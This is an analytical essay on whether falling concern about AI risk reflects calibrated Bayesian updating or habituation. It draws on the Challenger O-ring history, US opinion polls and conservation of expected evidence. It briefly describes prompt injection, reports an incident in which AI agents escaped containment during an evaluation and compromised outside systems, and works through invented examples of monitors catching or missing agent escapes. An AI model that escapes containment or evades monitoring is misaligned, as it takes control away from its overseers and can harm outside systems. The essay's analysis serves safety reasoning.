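# How to tell calibrated updating from habituation when concern about AI risk falls

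## Two explanations for falling concern, and how to tell them apart

When a person or an institution becomes less concerned about AI risk, there are two obvious explanations: they have learned that the risk is smaller than they thought, or they have got used to it. Other people have a reason to worry less only if the first explanation is right. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and often hard for the person or institution to tell apart too. Concern about AI has not fallen everywhere (the American public was more worried in 2026 than in 2021), so the question comes up for particular groups, periods and kinds of event. The question is older than AI, and the classic case involves a rubber seal on the space shuttle.

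### The shuttle's O-rings

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were stacks of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings at every joint to keep the burning gas in. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inch into one. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that nobody reported this at the top-level review for the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inch, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held. NASA kept flying on that margin. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, hot gas got past a primary ring in a joint between segments, and Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". Engineers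 then took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its primary ring had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed, and that the backup ring had begun to erode.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, responded with a formal launch constraint, which required the project to address the problem before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row. Challenger flew next, on 28 January 1986, with its joints at 31 degrees Fahrenheit. A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. At the hearings, a commissioner suggested to Mulloy that NASA had accepted more erosion for flight as it saw more of it, and Mulloy agreed.

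The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, traced the same slide in the main engines as in the boosters in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. The rule had been that sample engines must run without failure for twice as long as the time NASA wanted to certify. When turbine blades turned out to crack after as little as 1,375 seconds, 1,375 seconds became the limit, without the factor of two. Officials then argued that only a completely fractured blade counted as a failure, not a crack, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

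The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident expecting to find misconduct. In the thirteenth month, she discovered that the managers' supposed rule violations had actually followed NASA's rules (Vaughan 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). She came to explain the accident as "normalization of deviance", in which an organization comes to accept, step by step, what it once treated as a violation. Her 1996 book on the launch decision describes the same five parts in each step: a sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. The problem arose in the review. Engineers came to compare each new piece of damage with what the previous review had accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed no damage, so the standard shifted a long way without anyone deciding to change it.

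The order in which the evidence arrived also made the warnings easier to get used to. In *System Effects*, Vaughan sorts them into mixed, weak and routine signals. Signals were mixed when a clean flight followed a damaged one and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. They were weak when damage came in circumstances so unusual that a repeat looked unlikely (Thiokol described the cold before the January 1985 launch as the worst temperature change in Florida's history). They were routine when damage came so often that it began to look normal. NASA still grounded the shuttle for plainly lethal faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it got used to the ambiguous ones.

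Feynman compared NASA's launch decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejects the comparison in a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces, arguing that engineering analysis and a run of successful missions had convinced the decision-makers that it was safe to fly. The two views can be reconciled, since Feynman was judging the logic and Vaughan the state of mind. But if Vaughan is right, asking people whether they have updated on the evidence is nearly useless, because NASA's managers would have sincerely answered yes and had charts to support their answer.

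### What falls when concern falls

*Calibrated updating* means changing a risk estimate in the direction and by the amount that the evidence warrants. By a theorem called conservation of expected evidence, this rules out a fall that the person could have predicted. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated event, caused by the repetition and not by learning that the event is harmless. *Motivated decline* is a fall in concern driven by what a person would like to be true. All three can occur in one person at once. The booster managers, for example, had real test results, had seen burned rings many times, and had a launch schedule to keep.

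"Concern" is equally ambiguous. It can mean a probability, a feeling or conduct, and one can change without the others. By December 1985 Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, thought the danger was high enough that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seal, but the motors kept shipping. He testified at the hearings that he had voiced this view, but "not to the right people". NASA's formal conduct had become stricter in December 1982, when it reclassified the joint as one whose failure would destroy the vehicle, with no reliable backup. Yet the Commission found that managers still believed the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases.

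A person can also stop feeling alarmed without lowering their estimate of the risk. Someone who has thought for five years that AI has a ten per cent chance of causing a catastrophe will not have stayed frightened the whole time. This is habituation of the feeling, and whether it does harm depends on whether the person also does less about the risk. The change will show up in surveys of how worried people are, but not in surveys of their probability estimates.

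### Evidence that separates the explanations

Bayes' rule gives the size of a warranted change. In its simplest form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. For example, Feynman found that NASA's management put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. Assuming the flights were independent, the probability of 24 safe returns was almost exactly 1 on management's figure and 0.99^24, or about 0.79, on the engineers'. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.79, or about 1.27 in management's favour. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should then have given management's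 a probability of 56 per cent.

So five years of success were worth six percentage points. The lost flight, when it came, favoured the engineers by 1,000 to 1.

Even the six points are too generous, because the sum counts only safe returns and leaves out damage to the O-rings. Feynman argued that a machine with a one-in-100,000 risk should produce a string of perfect flights, whereas a much riskier one should produce troubles and near failures, as NASA's flights did. A calibrated observer who took the damage into account might well have raised their estimate of the risk over those 24 flights, while everybody around them was growing less worried.

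The same arithmetic works when the hypotheses are about the observer. Here, one hypothesis is that a person's concern fell through calibrated updating, and the other is that it fell through habituation. A *diagnostic sign* is an observation whose likelihood ratio between the two differs noticeably from 1. If both hypotheses start at 50 per cent, a sign that is three times as likely under calibrated updating raises the probability of calibrated updating to 75 per cent.

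Calm fails this test. A person may be calm about a risk because they have learned that it is small, have got used to it, or badly want it to be small. Each explanation is meant to account for the calm, so they all predict it and the ratio is near 1. Confidence fails for the same reason. The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing. A few days after the breakup, its programme manager held up a similar piece of foam and discounted it as a probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he told reporters, as Vaughan recounts.

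Four other observations look more promising, and the O-ring history has an example of each.

- The person wrote down in advance what would alarm them, and acted on it when it happened. NASA had the launch constraint, which is half of this. The six waivers show the other half missing.
- Their beliefs move on the variables that predict the harm. On the night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. They had left out the undamaged flights. With those included, the Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below and on three of the twenty at 66 or above.
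- Their forecasts held up. Thiokol's model put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inch, and later at 0.070. The nozzle ring lost 0.171.
- They track severity, meaning how much harm an incident did or could have done, and not only how often something goes wrong. Counted by safe returns, the shuttle's record was perfect until the day it wasn't. Counted by what the gas was doing to the rings, it had been giving warnings since 1981.

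None of these is proof, and they are more informative in one direction than the other. Most people who update sensibly never write down a criterion, so the lack of one is only weak evidence of habituation. It is much stronger evidence if someone wrote down a criterion and then ignored it once it was met.

Waiting to see who turns out to be right is a poor test, because one outcome is weak evidence about how somebody reasoned. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, NASA had a 79 per cent chance of getting through those 24 flights without one, and its bad reasoning would probably have looked sound. A habituated person can also be right by luck, and a careful person who has good grounds for giving an event a one per cent chance will sometimes see it happen. A long series of outcomes would be better evidence, but for the largest AI risks, collecting one would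 mean risking catastrophe repeatedly.

### The idea applied to AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI products in a December 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and whose concern he shares. Rehberger focuses on prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that a language model will read. He argues that models cannot reliably resist this, yet companies let their output trigger consequential actions. Because this usually goes well, he says, companies become less careful or drop human checks because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

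As in the shuttle calculation, a quiet period supports "secure" over "insecure but not yet attacked" only to the extent that attackers were really trying. The problem may be worse for AI because attackers, unlike cold weather, can wait for a more valuable target. The quoted passage includes no measurement showing that a particular company relaxed because of a quiet period rather than because its defences had improved.

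Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make the fuller case in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. From Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, they identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organizational structure that keeps safety information from the people who decide, and regulators who lose their independence. They find all four at the leading AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one. Safety teams work apart from the people who decide on releases, and the companies write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. The paper also cites an incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and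 compromised outside systems. This was a serious failure, but it would be evidence of normalization only if there were also a record of earlier warnings of the same kind that people had looked at and accepted.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that "consistency is not proof" and that the full evidence for normalization appears only after the disaster. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, but these facts fit an organization learning under difficult conditions about as well as they fit normalization, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Barkett and colleagues add that AI failures are harder to see and measure than a burned O-ring, and that people in AI talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

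They do propose a partial test that could distinguish the two explanations. If companies are learning, revisions to their safety policies should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing, revisions should follow what competitors do, and the wording should grow more permissive over time. Anyone can check this by comparing the published versions of the policies, including the rewritten safety thresholds. The test will be hard to apply to events such as a rival's new model, which adds to the competitive pressure and also provides new information about what such models can do.

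The larger weakness is the choice of cases. All three ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues accept that they show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they end that way. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) makes the kind of comparison that is missing, between NASA and American air traffic control. Both are government operations that run on deadlines and have been short of money for decades, but NASA lost two shuttles while air traffic control has largely stayed safe. One difference Vaughan stresses is that the shuttle was experimental, while airliners are standardized. AI is more like the shuttle in this respect, which supports Barkett and colleagues' argument. Still, this resemblance can only affect the prior odds, the guess somebody makes about an organization before looking at what it did. It cannot show that any particular fall in concern, at a company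 or in a person, was habituation.

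## Surveys: where concern about AI has risen and where it has fallen

Habituation can only explain a fall in concern if there has been one, and among the American public as a whole there has been none since 2021. Pew Research Center has asked US adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in November 2021. The total is less interesting than the breakdown by age in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*:

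| Per cent more concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that the 2021 question was worded differently, with an opening sentence about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The change in wording can't explain the rise, because Pew was already using the current wording in December 2022, when the figure was still 38 per cent. Nearly all of the rise came in the next eight months, as ChatGPT first reached a mass audience.

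After that the total stayed between 50 and 52 per cent for three years, while AI models became far more capable. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, and the two changes cancelled each other out. Pew's commentary concentrates on the young, but the fall among the middle-aged is the clearest decline in general concern in any of these polls. Sampling error is unlikely to explain all of it, because concern in this group fell three times in a row, though anyone who searches enough subgroups will find one that fell. Nearly all the movement was into "equally concerned and excited", as the share who were more excited than concerned only rose from 7 to 8 per cent.

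### Extinction and jobs

Pew's question covers everything a person might dislike about AI, while the polling company YouGov asks more narrowly how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, found that 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov found 43 per cent that November. The figure had dropped to 36 per cent by the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and was 37 per cent the following March. YouGov found 43 per cent again in June 2025.

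Concern about extinction fell by ten points in twenty months, then rose by seven points in the next seven months. The fall is too big to be sampling error, but YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves out all such polls because they can be badly biased. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, but the bias may not be constant. Part of the fall may also have come from a news story fading, since the April 2023 poll was taken less than two weeks after a prominent open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

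The question also does not separate how worried people are from how likely they think extinction is, so it is unclear which fell. In another poll in April 2023, YouGov asked how likely various causes were to wipe out humanity, and 44 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to do so. Repeating the two questions together would help show which changed. If worry fell while perceived likelihood stayed the same, that would point towards habituation.

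People have mostly become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. The share of adults who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. Gallup asked a similar question about the next 10 years and found a rise from 73 to 79 per cent in a year. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported a rise from 56 to 70 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026.

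Workers' expectations for their own industry are the exception. In August 2024, 48 per cent of workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, but by June 2025 only 31 per cent did. Over roughly the same months, the share of Americans who thought AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34 to 47 per cent, so the drop among workers was not part of a general fall in concern. By April 2026 the figure for workers had risen again to 41 per cent, in a survey that included about 500 of them (YouGov, 2026).

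Meanwhile, the share of workers worried about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI hardly moved, staying between 34 and 36 per cent in all five polls from July 2023 to April 2026. Habituation should reduce the worry and leave the estimate unchanged. With worry steady, the 17-point fall in the estimate looks more like people changing their minds about the labour market. The polls don't show whether they had good grounds for doing so, and the rebound suggests that they weren't very sure.

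### The polls of autumn 2026

By September 2026 the public had heard that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, and that a researcher had left Anthropic over fears for humanity's survival. Pollsters then found a lot of concern, but few repeated an earlier question. Ipsos did in its poll for Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), finding that 39 per cent of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society. This was the highest share since the series began in March, up from 36 per cent a month earlier. The margin of error was three points, so the rise could be chance.

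Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, against 55 per cent in March 2026 and 44 per cent in April 2025. The large rise therefore came before the summer's incidents, and the poll detected no further increase after them. The question was about daily life, and an agent hacking a company changes very little in most people's day, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the public has stopped reacting to incidents.

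The other autumn results give levels of concern but no trend. Quinnipiac also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious". AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 per cent of respondents to an AP-NORC poll in October said AI was developing "too fast".

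These figures can't be reliably combined with other pollsters' earlier ones to show a trend, because the differences between pollsters are as large as any change over time that one might hope to find. October's 64 per cent is lower than the 71 per cent of Americans who told YouGov (2026) in May that AI development was moving too fast. But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found 63 per cent in February, with another 16 per cent not sure. Excluding the unsure, as YouGov's figures seem to, raises Pew's 63 per cent to 75. Likewise, Quinnipiac's 73 per cent does not mean that fear of extinction has risen sharply since YouGov's 43 per cent in 2025, because "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end".

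There is no sign of a decline in Britain either, where YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026. The closest figure for people in the industry comes from early 2026, when YouGov found that 43 per cent of Americans who had ever worked in technology were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41 per cent of all adults. That is a single reading and isn't specific to AI, and most of those people have presumably never worked at an AI company, so these polls can't show whether the staff of AI companies have become calmer.

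### Same question, different people

Nearly all these series are *repeated cross-sections*, in which the pollster asks a fresh sample the same question each time and compares the totals. (Pew draws its samples from a standing pool of people, but its published trend also compares totals.) If concern holds steady at 50 per cent, the same half of the country may have been concerned throughout, or a fifth of the public may have stopped being concerned while another fifth became concerned.

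The people in an age group also change between surveys. About a fifth of those who were 50 to 64 in 2023 had turned 65 by 2026, and people who had been 47 to 49 took their place. In 2023, 48 per cent of the newcomers' age group were concerned, compared with 59 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. If nobody had changed their mind, this turnover would have lowered the older group's figure by about two points, a small part of the 12-point fall. Turnover matters more among adults under 30, because about two in five of those in 2026 had been too young for the 2021 survey, and nobody knows what they would have told Pew then.

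Pew's plateau would be hard to interpret even if every sample contained the same people, because three different explanations fit it. People may have found new reasons to worry and got used to the old ones at about the same rate. They may have expected rapid progress back in 2023 and had no reason to change their minds when it came. Or they may have become more frightened without the survey showing it, because somebody who goes from uneasy to terrified gives Pew the same answer both times.

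A *panel*, which interviews the same people again, avoids some of these problems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,241 of them again in June and July. The share who expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative went from 41.9 to 39.5 per cent. Among people interviewed twice, the average change was a fall of 1.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 5.1-point fall to a 2.3-point rise, so there was no detectable change. The panel was still large enough to detect a big shift, since opposition to new local data centres rose by 12.5 points among the same respondents.

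Individual answers changed more than the average did. The correlation between a person's first and second answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Some of that movement will have been real changes of mind and some careless answering, and two interviews are not enough to separate them.

The Annenberg figures also show a pattern that looks like a small case of habituation but could also come from people moving between groups. The share expecting a negative impact fell from 34 to 29 per cent among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and from 47 to 40 per cent among light users, but rose from 46 to 54 per cent among non-users. Annenberg sorted people into these groups afresh each time, and the share who had not used AI in the past month grew from 16 to 21 per cent. If pessimistic users stopped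 using AI, their move into the non-user group could produce the whole pattern without anyone's opinion changing between the two interviews. Annenberg could check this by keeping its repeat respondents in the groups they started in, a comparison that its topline report does not include.

### Does using AI make people less worried?

Among the public as a whole, concern about AI has risen as use has grown, the opposite of what we would expect if simple habituation made people less afraid of AI the more they used it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use rose from 14 to 21 per cent of adults between April and November 2025, while the share who never used AI fell from 51 to 38 per cent. Over a period that includes those months, Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure rose by 11 points.

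In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 27 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a negative effect on society, against 47 per cent of all adults. This fits the idea that using AI reduces concern, but people who like AI presumably use it more, so the gap would exist even if using it changed nobody's mind. When YouGov asked about extinction in April 2023, frequent users were more concerned than people who never used AI (63 per cent against 37 per cent). Early users may have followed the arguments about AI most closely. In the late-2024 poll, too, concern about extinction was higher among those who said they knew a great deal about AI (49 per cent) than among all adults (36 per cent).

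YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern about extinction rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. Different exposure to AI probably doesn't explain the gap, since 33 per cent of Democrats and 34 per cent of Republicans were heavy users in Annenberg's summer survey. If use were the main influence on worry, concern should have changed by roughly the same amount in both groups.

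These polls could miss habituation, because people get used to a particular kind of event and the pollsters ask about AI in general. NASA got used to ambiguous faults but not to plainly lethal ones. Similarly, people could become more worried about AI every year while paying less attention to each new report of, say, a chatbot giving out dangerous instructions. New kinds of incident, such as agents breaking out of a test, would raise general concern even as familiar kinds became less alarming. Annenberg's result on data centres shows that a specific worry can change a lot in four months while general concern stays the same, although in that case the specific worry was growing.

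To test the reply, a pollster would have to ask comparable samples the same question after each incident of one kind, and record how severe each incident was. If alarm fell from one incident to the next while severity stayed the same, the public would be reacting less to the same thing, but it might have correctly learned that such incidents do little harm. None of the repeated questions above is about a kind of incident, so these polls count against the simple account and leave the narrower one untested.

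## Probability theory: when a falling risk estimate is legitimate

Whether people are right to react less to each new incident of one kind depends on how reassuring the incidents actually were. Probability theory does not settle what a particular AI incident means, but it does limit how people can respond to incidents in general, because not every possible outcome can lower the risk estimate. This limit applies to concern measured as a probability, not to feelings.

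### Conservation of expected evidence

Imagine a company whose AI agents occasionally escape from the environment in which it tests them. An observer thinks the hazard is either high or low. A quiet year, meaning one without an escape, has a probability of 0.80 if the hazard is high and 0.95 if it is low. The observer starts with a 20 per cent probability that the hazard is high. (All these numbers are invented.)

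Before the year begins, the probability that it will be quiet is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.92. High hazard contributes 0.16 of that, so after a quiet year the estimate should fall to 0.16 / 0.92, or 17.4 per cent. An escape has a probability of 0.08, to which high and low hazard contribute 0.04 each, so an escape should raise the estimate to 50 per cent. Weighting each result by its probability gives:

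0.92 × 17.4% + 0.08 × 50% = 20%

The average is the estimate the observer started with, and it would have been with any other numbers too. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave this rule its name and a short proof. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The first line holds because, if H is true, E either happens or doesn't. The second line follows from the definition of P(H | E), the probability of H once E has happened. The right-hand side of the second line is the average of the two estimates the person might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who expects their estimate to be lower next year, on average, should therefore lower it today.

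The result is the law of total expectation applied to the probability of a hypothesis, and it is much older than its name. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) cite versions of it going back decades. They also point out that it holds however far ahead a person looks, so the average estimate after a hundred more observations is the same as after one.

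### When every outcome reassures

A second observer accepts all the same probabilities, but responds to an escape by saying "it was caught" and lowers the estimate to 15 per cent. After a quiet year this observer goes down as well, to 17.4 per cent. The average becomes:

0.92 × 17.4% + 0.08 × 15% = 17.2%

That is below 20 per cent, so the second observer has broken the rule. Starting from 17.2 per cent wouldn't help, because with the same probabilities an escape should then raise the estimate to 45 per cent. No starting point between 0 and 100 per cent allows both outcomes to lower the estimate.

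Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, and took a good life as proof too, since witches supposedly tried to look virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. Spee could see the mistake because he had met many of the accused. Someone who attended a single trial would have heard only one fact and one explanation of it, which might have sounded reasonable.

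A single AI incident is like a single trial in this respect. NASA's engineers came close to the same mistake when they found reassurance both in flights with undamaged O-rings and in flights with damaged ones, using a separate argument for each. Only someone who compared the two arguments would have noticed that no flight short of a disaster could have counted as evidence against flying.

A person can catch this by writing down the possible outcomes before anyone knows the result, giving each a probability and a resulting estimate, and checking that the weighted average of those estimates equals their present one. If every resulting estimate is lower than the present one, no set of probabilities will make the average match. A published threshold for alarm is only part of such a record, since it leaves out how good outcomes would change the estimate. The check detects only inconsistency, so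 someone with a foolishly low estimate can easily pass it.

The probabilities an observer writes down also determine how fast concern should fade after a scare. In the invented example, an escape multiplies the odds of high hazard by 4 (0.20 / 0.05) and a quiet year multiplies them by 0.84, so it takes about eight quiet years to undo the effect of one escape. An observer whose estimate rises to 50 per cent after an escape and returns to 20 per cent by the following summer needs further evidence to justify the drop, such as a repair that has clearly lowered the hazard. Without such evidence, the quick drop looks a lot like habituation.

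### When "it was caught" is evidence of safety

The second observer might still have been right to relax. "Monitoring caught an escape" is a more detailed observation than "there was an escape", and its probabilities can be different. Suppose monitoring catches 85 per cent of escapes if the hazard is low but only 15 per cent if it is high, perhaps because a careless company is bad at both prevention and monitoring. Suppose also that the missed escapes come to light later. There are then three possible outcomes:

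| Outcome | Probability if hazard is high | Probability if hazard is low | Overall probability | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escape | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 17.4% |
| Escape, caught | 0.03 | 0.0425 | 0.04 | 15% |
| Escape, missed at first | 0.17 | 0.0075 | 0.04 | 85% |

Now 15 per cent is the right estimate after a caught escape, and the average is again 20 per cent. But anyone who accepts these numbers must also raise their estimate to 85 per cent if the monitors miss an escape.

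A caught escape should lower the risk estimate only under extreme assumptions. Escapes are four times as frequent when the hazard is high, so monitoring would have to catch more than four times as large a share of them when the hazard is low. If it caught 80 per cent when the hazard is low and 40 per cent when it is high, a caught escape should raise the estimate from 20 to 33 per cent. This is a smaller increase than after learning only that an escape had happened, which should raise the estimate to 50 per cent.

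So a disagreement over whether the catch was good news is a disagreement about two percentages, and people can commit to estimates of both before there is an incident to explain away. The company could also stage escapes and count how many its monitors notice, which would be better evidence than one catch.

The result changes again if missed escapes never come to light, because a year with one then looks quiet. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, argues that the possible updates must balance between observing something and not observing it, rather than between observing it and observing its opposite. With the shares in the table, an apparently quiet year has a probability of 0.97 if the hazard is high and 0.9575 if it is low, so it should raise the estimated probability of a high hazard from 20 to 20.2 per cent. The rise is tiny, but an observer who is reassured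 by caught escapes and would never hear about the others can't also be reassured by an apparently quiet year.

Who reports the catch also matters. Demski used to dismiss evidence from anyone who had picked it to support a conclusion, and now thinks this throws away information. The better method is to work out how strong a case to expect given the selection, and to update on how the actual case differs from that. A company would generally rather announce the escapes it caught than the ones it missed, whether its monitoring is good or bad, so the announcement should change little. A company that also published its missed escapes would be revealing more than people had reason to expect.

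### Predictable falls

The rule constrains only the average change in an estimate, so a rational person can sometimes predict which way theirs will probably move. Treating any steady decline as suspicious is therefore a mistake, though a common one. In an essay on predictable changes of mind about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99 per cent sure that Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. This person has a 99 per cent chance of becoming slightly more confident and a 1 per cent chance of dropping to zero.

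The first observer of the AI company is in a similar position. Five quiet years in a row have a probability of 68 per cent and would lower the estimate from 20 per cent to 9.6. The observer can therefore say today, "I will probably be half as worried in five years' time," without making an error, provided that they would raise the estimate to 43 per cent, on average, in the other 32 per cent of cases.

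Lewis (2023) says in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that forecasters see such lopsided expectations all the time. In one of Lewis's examples, somebody who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60 per cent chance of winning the 2022 French presidential election should have expected most of the coming news to favour him. Their estimate might have risen to 63 per cent on good news and fallen to 54 per cent on bad, with good news twice as likely as bad so that the average stayed at 60. Lewis concludes that a steady trend is "a very unreliable indicator of irrationality", and that it takes a track record across many questions to show that a forecaster updates too slowly.

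Anyone who thinks a danger will come soon or never should expect a steady fall for as long as it doesn't come. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out how this goes for a letter that has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If L₀ is the initial probability that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number already searched in vain, then:

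probability that it is in the desk at all = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

probability that it is in the next drawer = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

After four empty drawers, the first probability has fallen from 80 to 67 per cent and the second has risen from 10 to 17 per cent. After seven, both are 33 per cent. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist whose dean might call between ten and eleven in the morning. By half past ten, the geneticist was right to think it less likely that the dean would call at all, and also right to be more nervous about putting the next bottle of fruit flies to sleep, in case the call came while they were under.

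Waiting for an AI catastrophe can have the same structure. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of one within ten years, with each year equally likely, and no chance after that. After five years without a catastrophe, they should lower their overall estimate to 33 per cent. But they should raise their estimate for the sixth year from 5 per cent to 6.7 per cent. If they have become less worried about the coming year too, they have relaxed too much. The rise in the estimate for the sixth year depends on the ten-year window. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is either constant or zero, with no deadline, should lower both their overall estimate and their estimate for the coming year.

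An estimate can also rise predictably before it falls. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat is 80 per cent sure that there is a waterfall two miles downriver. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. If there is one, it has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill them, so they start with an 8 per cent risk of dying. There is an 80 per cent chance that they will see no sign and their estimate will rise to 10 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that they will see the sign and it will fall to zero. Their worry will therefore probably increase, even though the waterfall is unlikely to kill them.

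Carlsmith thinks someone can sensibly consider very powerful AI likely and a catastrophe unlikely even then. This person should expect to worry more as such AI approaches and less once it has arrived and done no great harm. A fall in their risk estimate is legitimate at that point, or earlier if they get evidence of how dangerous the AI will be. If the estimate falls before then without such evidence, habituation is the likelier explanation.

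Even predictable rises have a limit. A person should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will later be x times as high. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should see at most a 10 per cent chance of their estimate ever reaching 10 per cent, because otherwise those cases alone would bring their average later estimate above 1 per cent. In the waterfall case, the estimate rises from 8 to 10 per cent, so a passenger who jumps to 50 per cent after not seeing the sign must have learned something else or started with the wrong number.

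Large falls in a risk estimate are not as tightly limited as large rises. Someone at 20 per cent can have as much as an 82 per cent chance of later being at 2 per cent, provided that in the remaining cases they become certain that the danger is real. A tenfold fall is therefore weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a tenfold rise. The test is whether the person was ever prepared to raise their estimate.

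A steady trend is suspect when it comes from counting the same evidence several times. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* defends slow one-way changes on much the same grounds as Lewis, but a reader's reply to it describes people who make this mistake. Suppose ten people in an office each relax because of the same quiet year, and announce it one after another. A colleague who lowers their estimate a little at every announcement, as if each were independent evidence, counts one quiet year ten times. The colleague should reverse part of the change, but someone who noticed only the trend might be tempted to continue it.

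### What a quiet period is worth

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) treats the absence of predicted events as evidence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could redesign itself, and that each version would be better at designing the next. El Louadi says that in the sixty years since, nobody had observed this or the lethal misalignment that was supposed to follow, and that their absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe.

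The direction of the update is reasonable, but El Louadi never says how big it should be. For most of those sixty years the likelihood ratio was almost exactly 1, because no computer in 1975 could have redesigned itself, whether or not the computers of 2030 will be able to.

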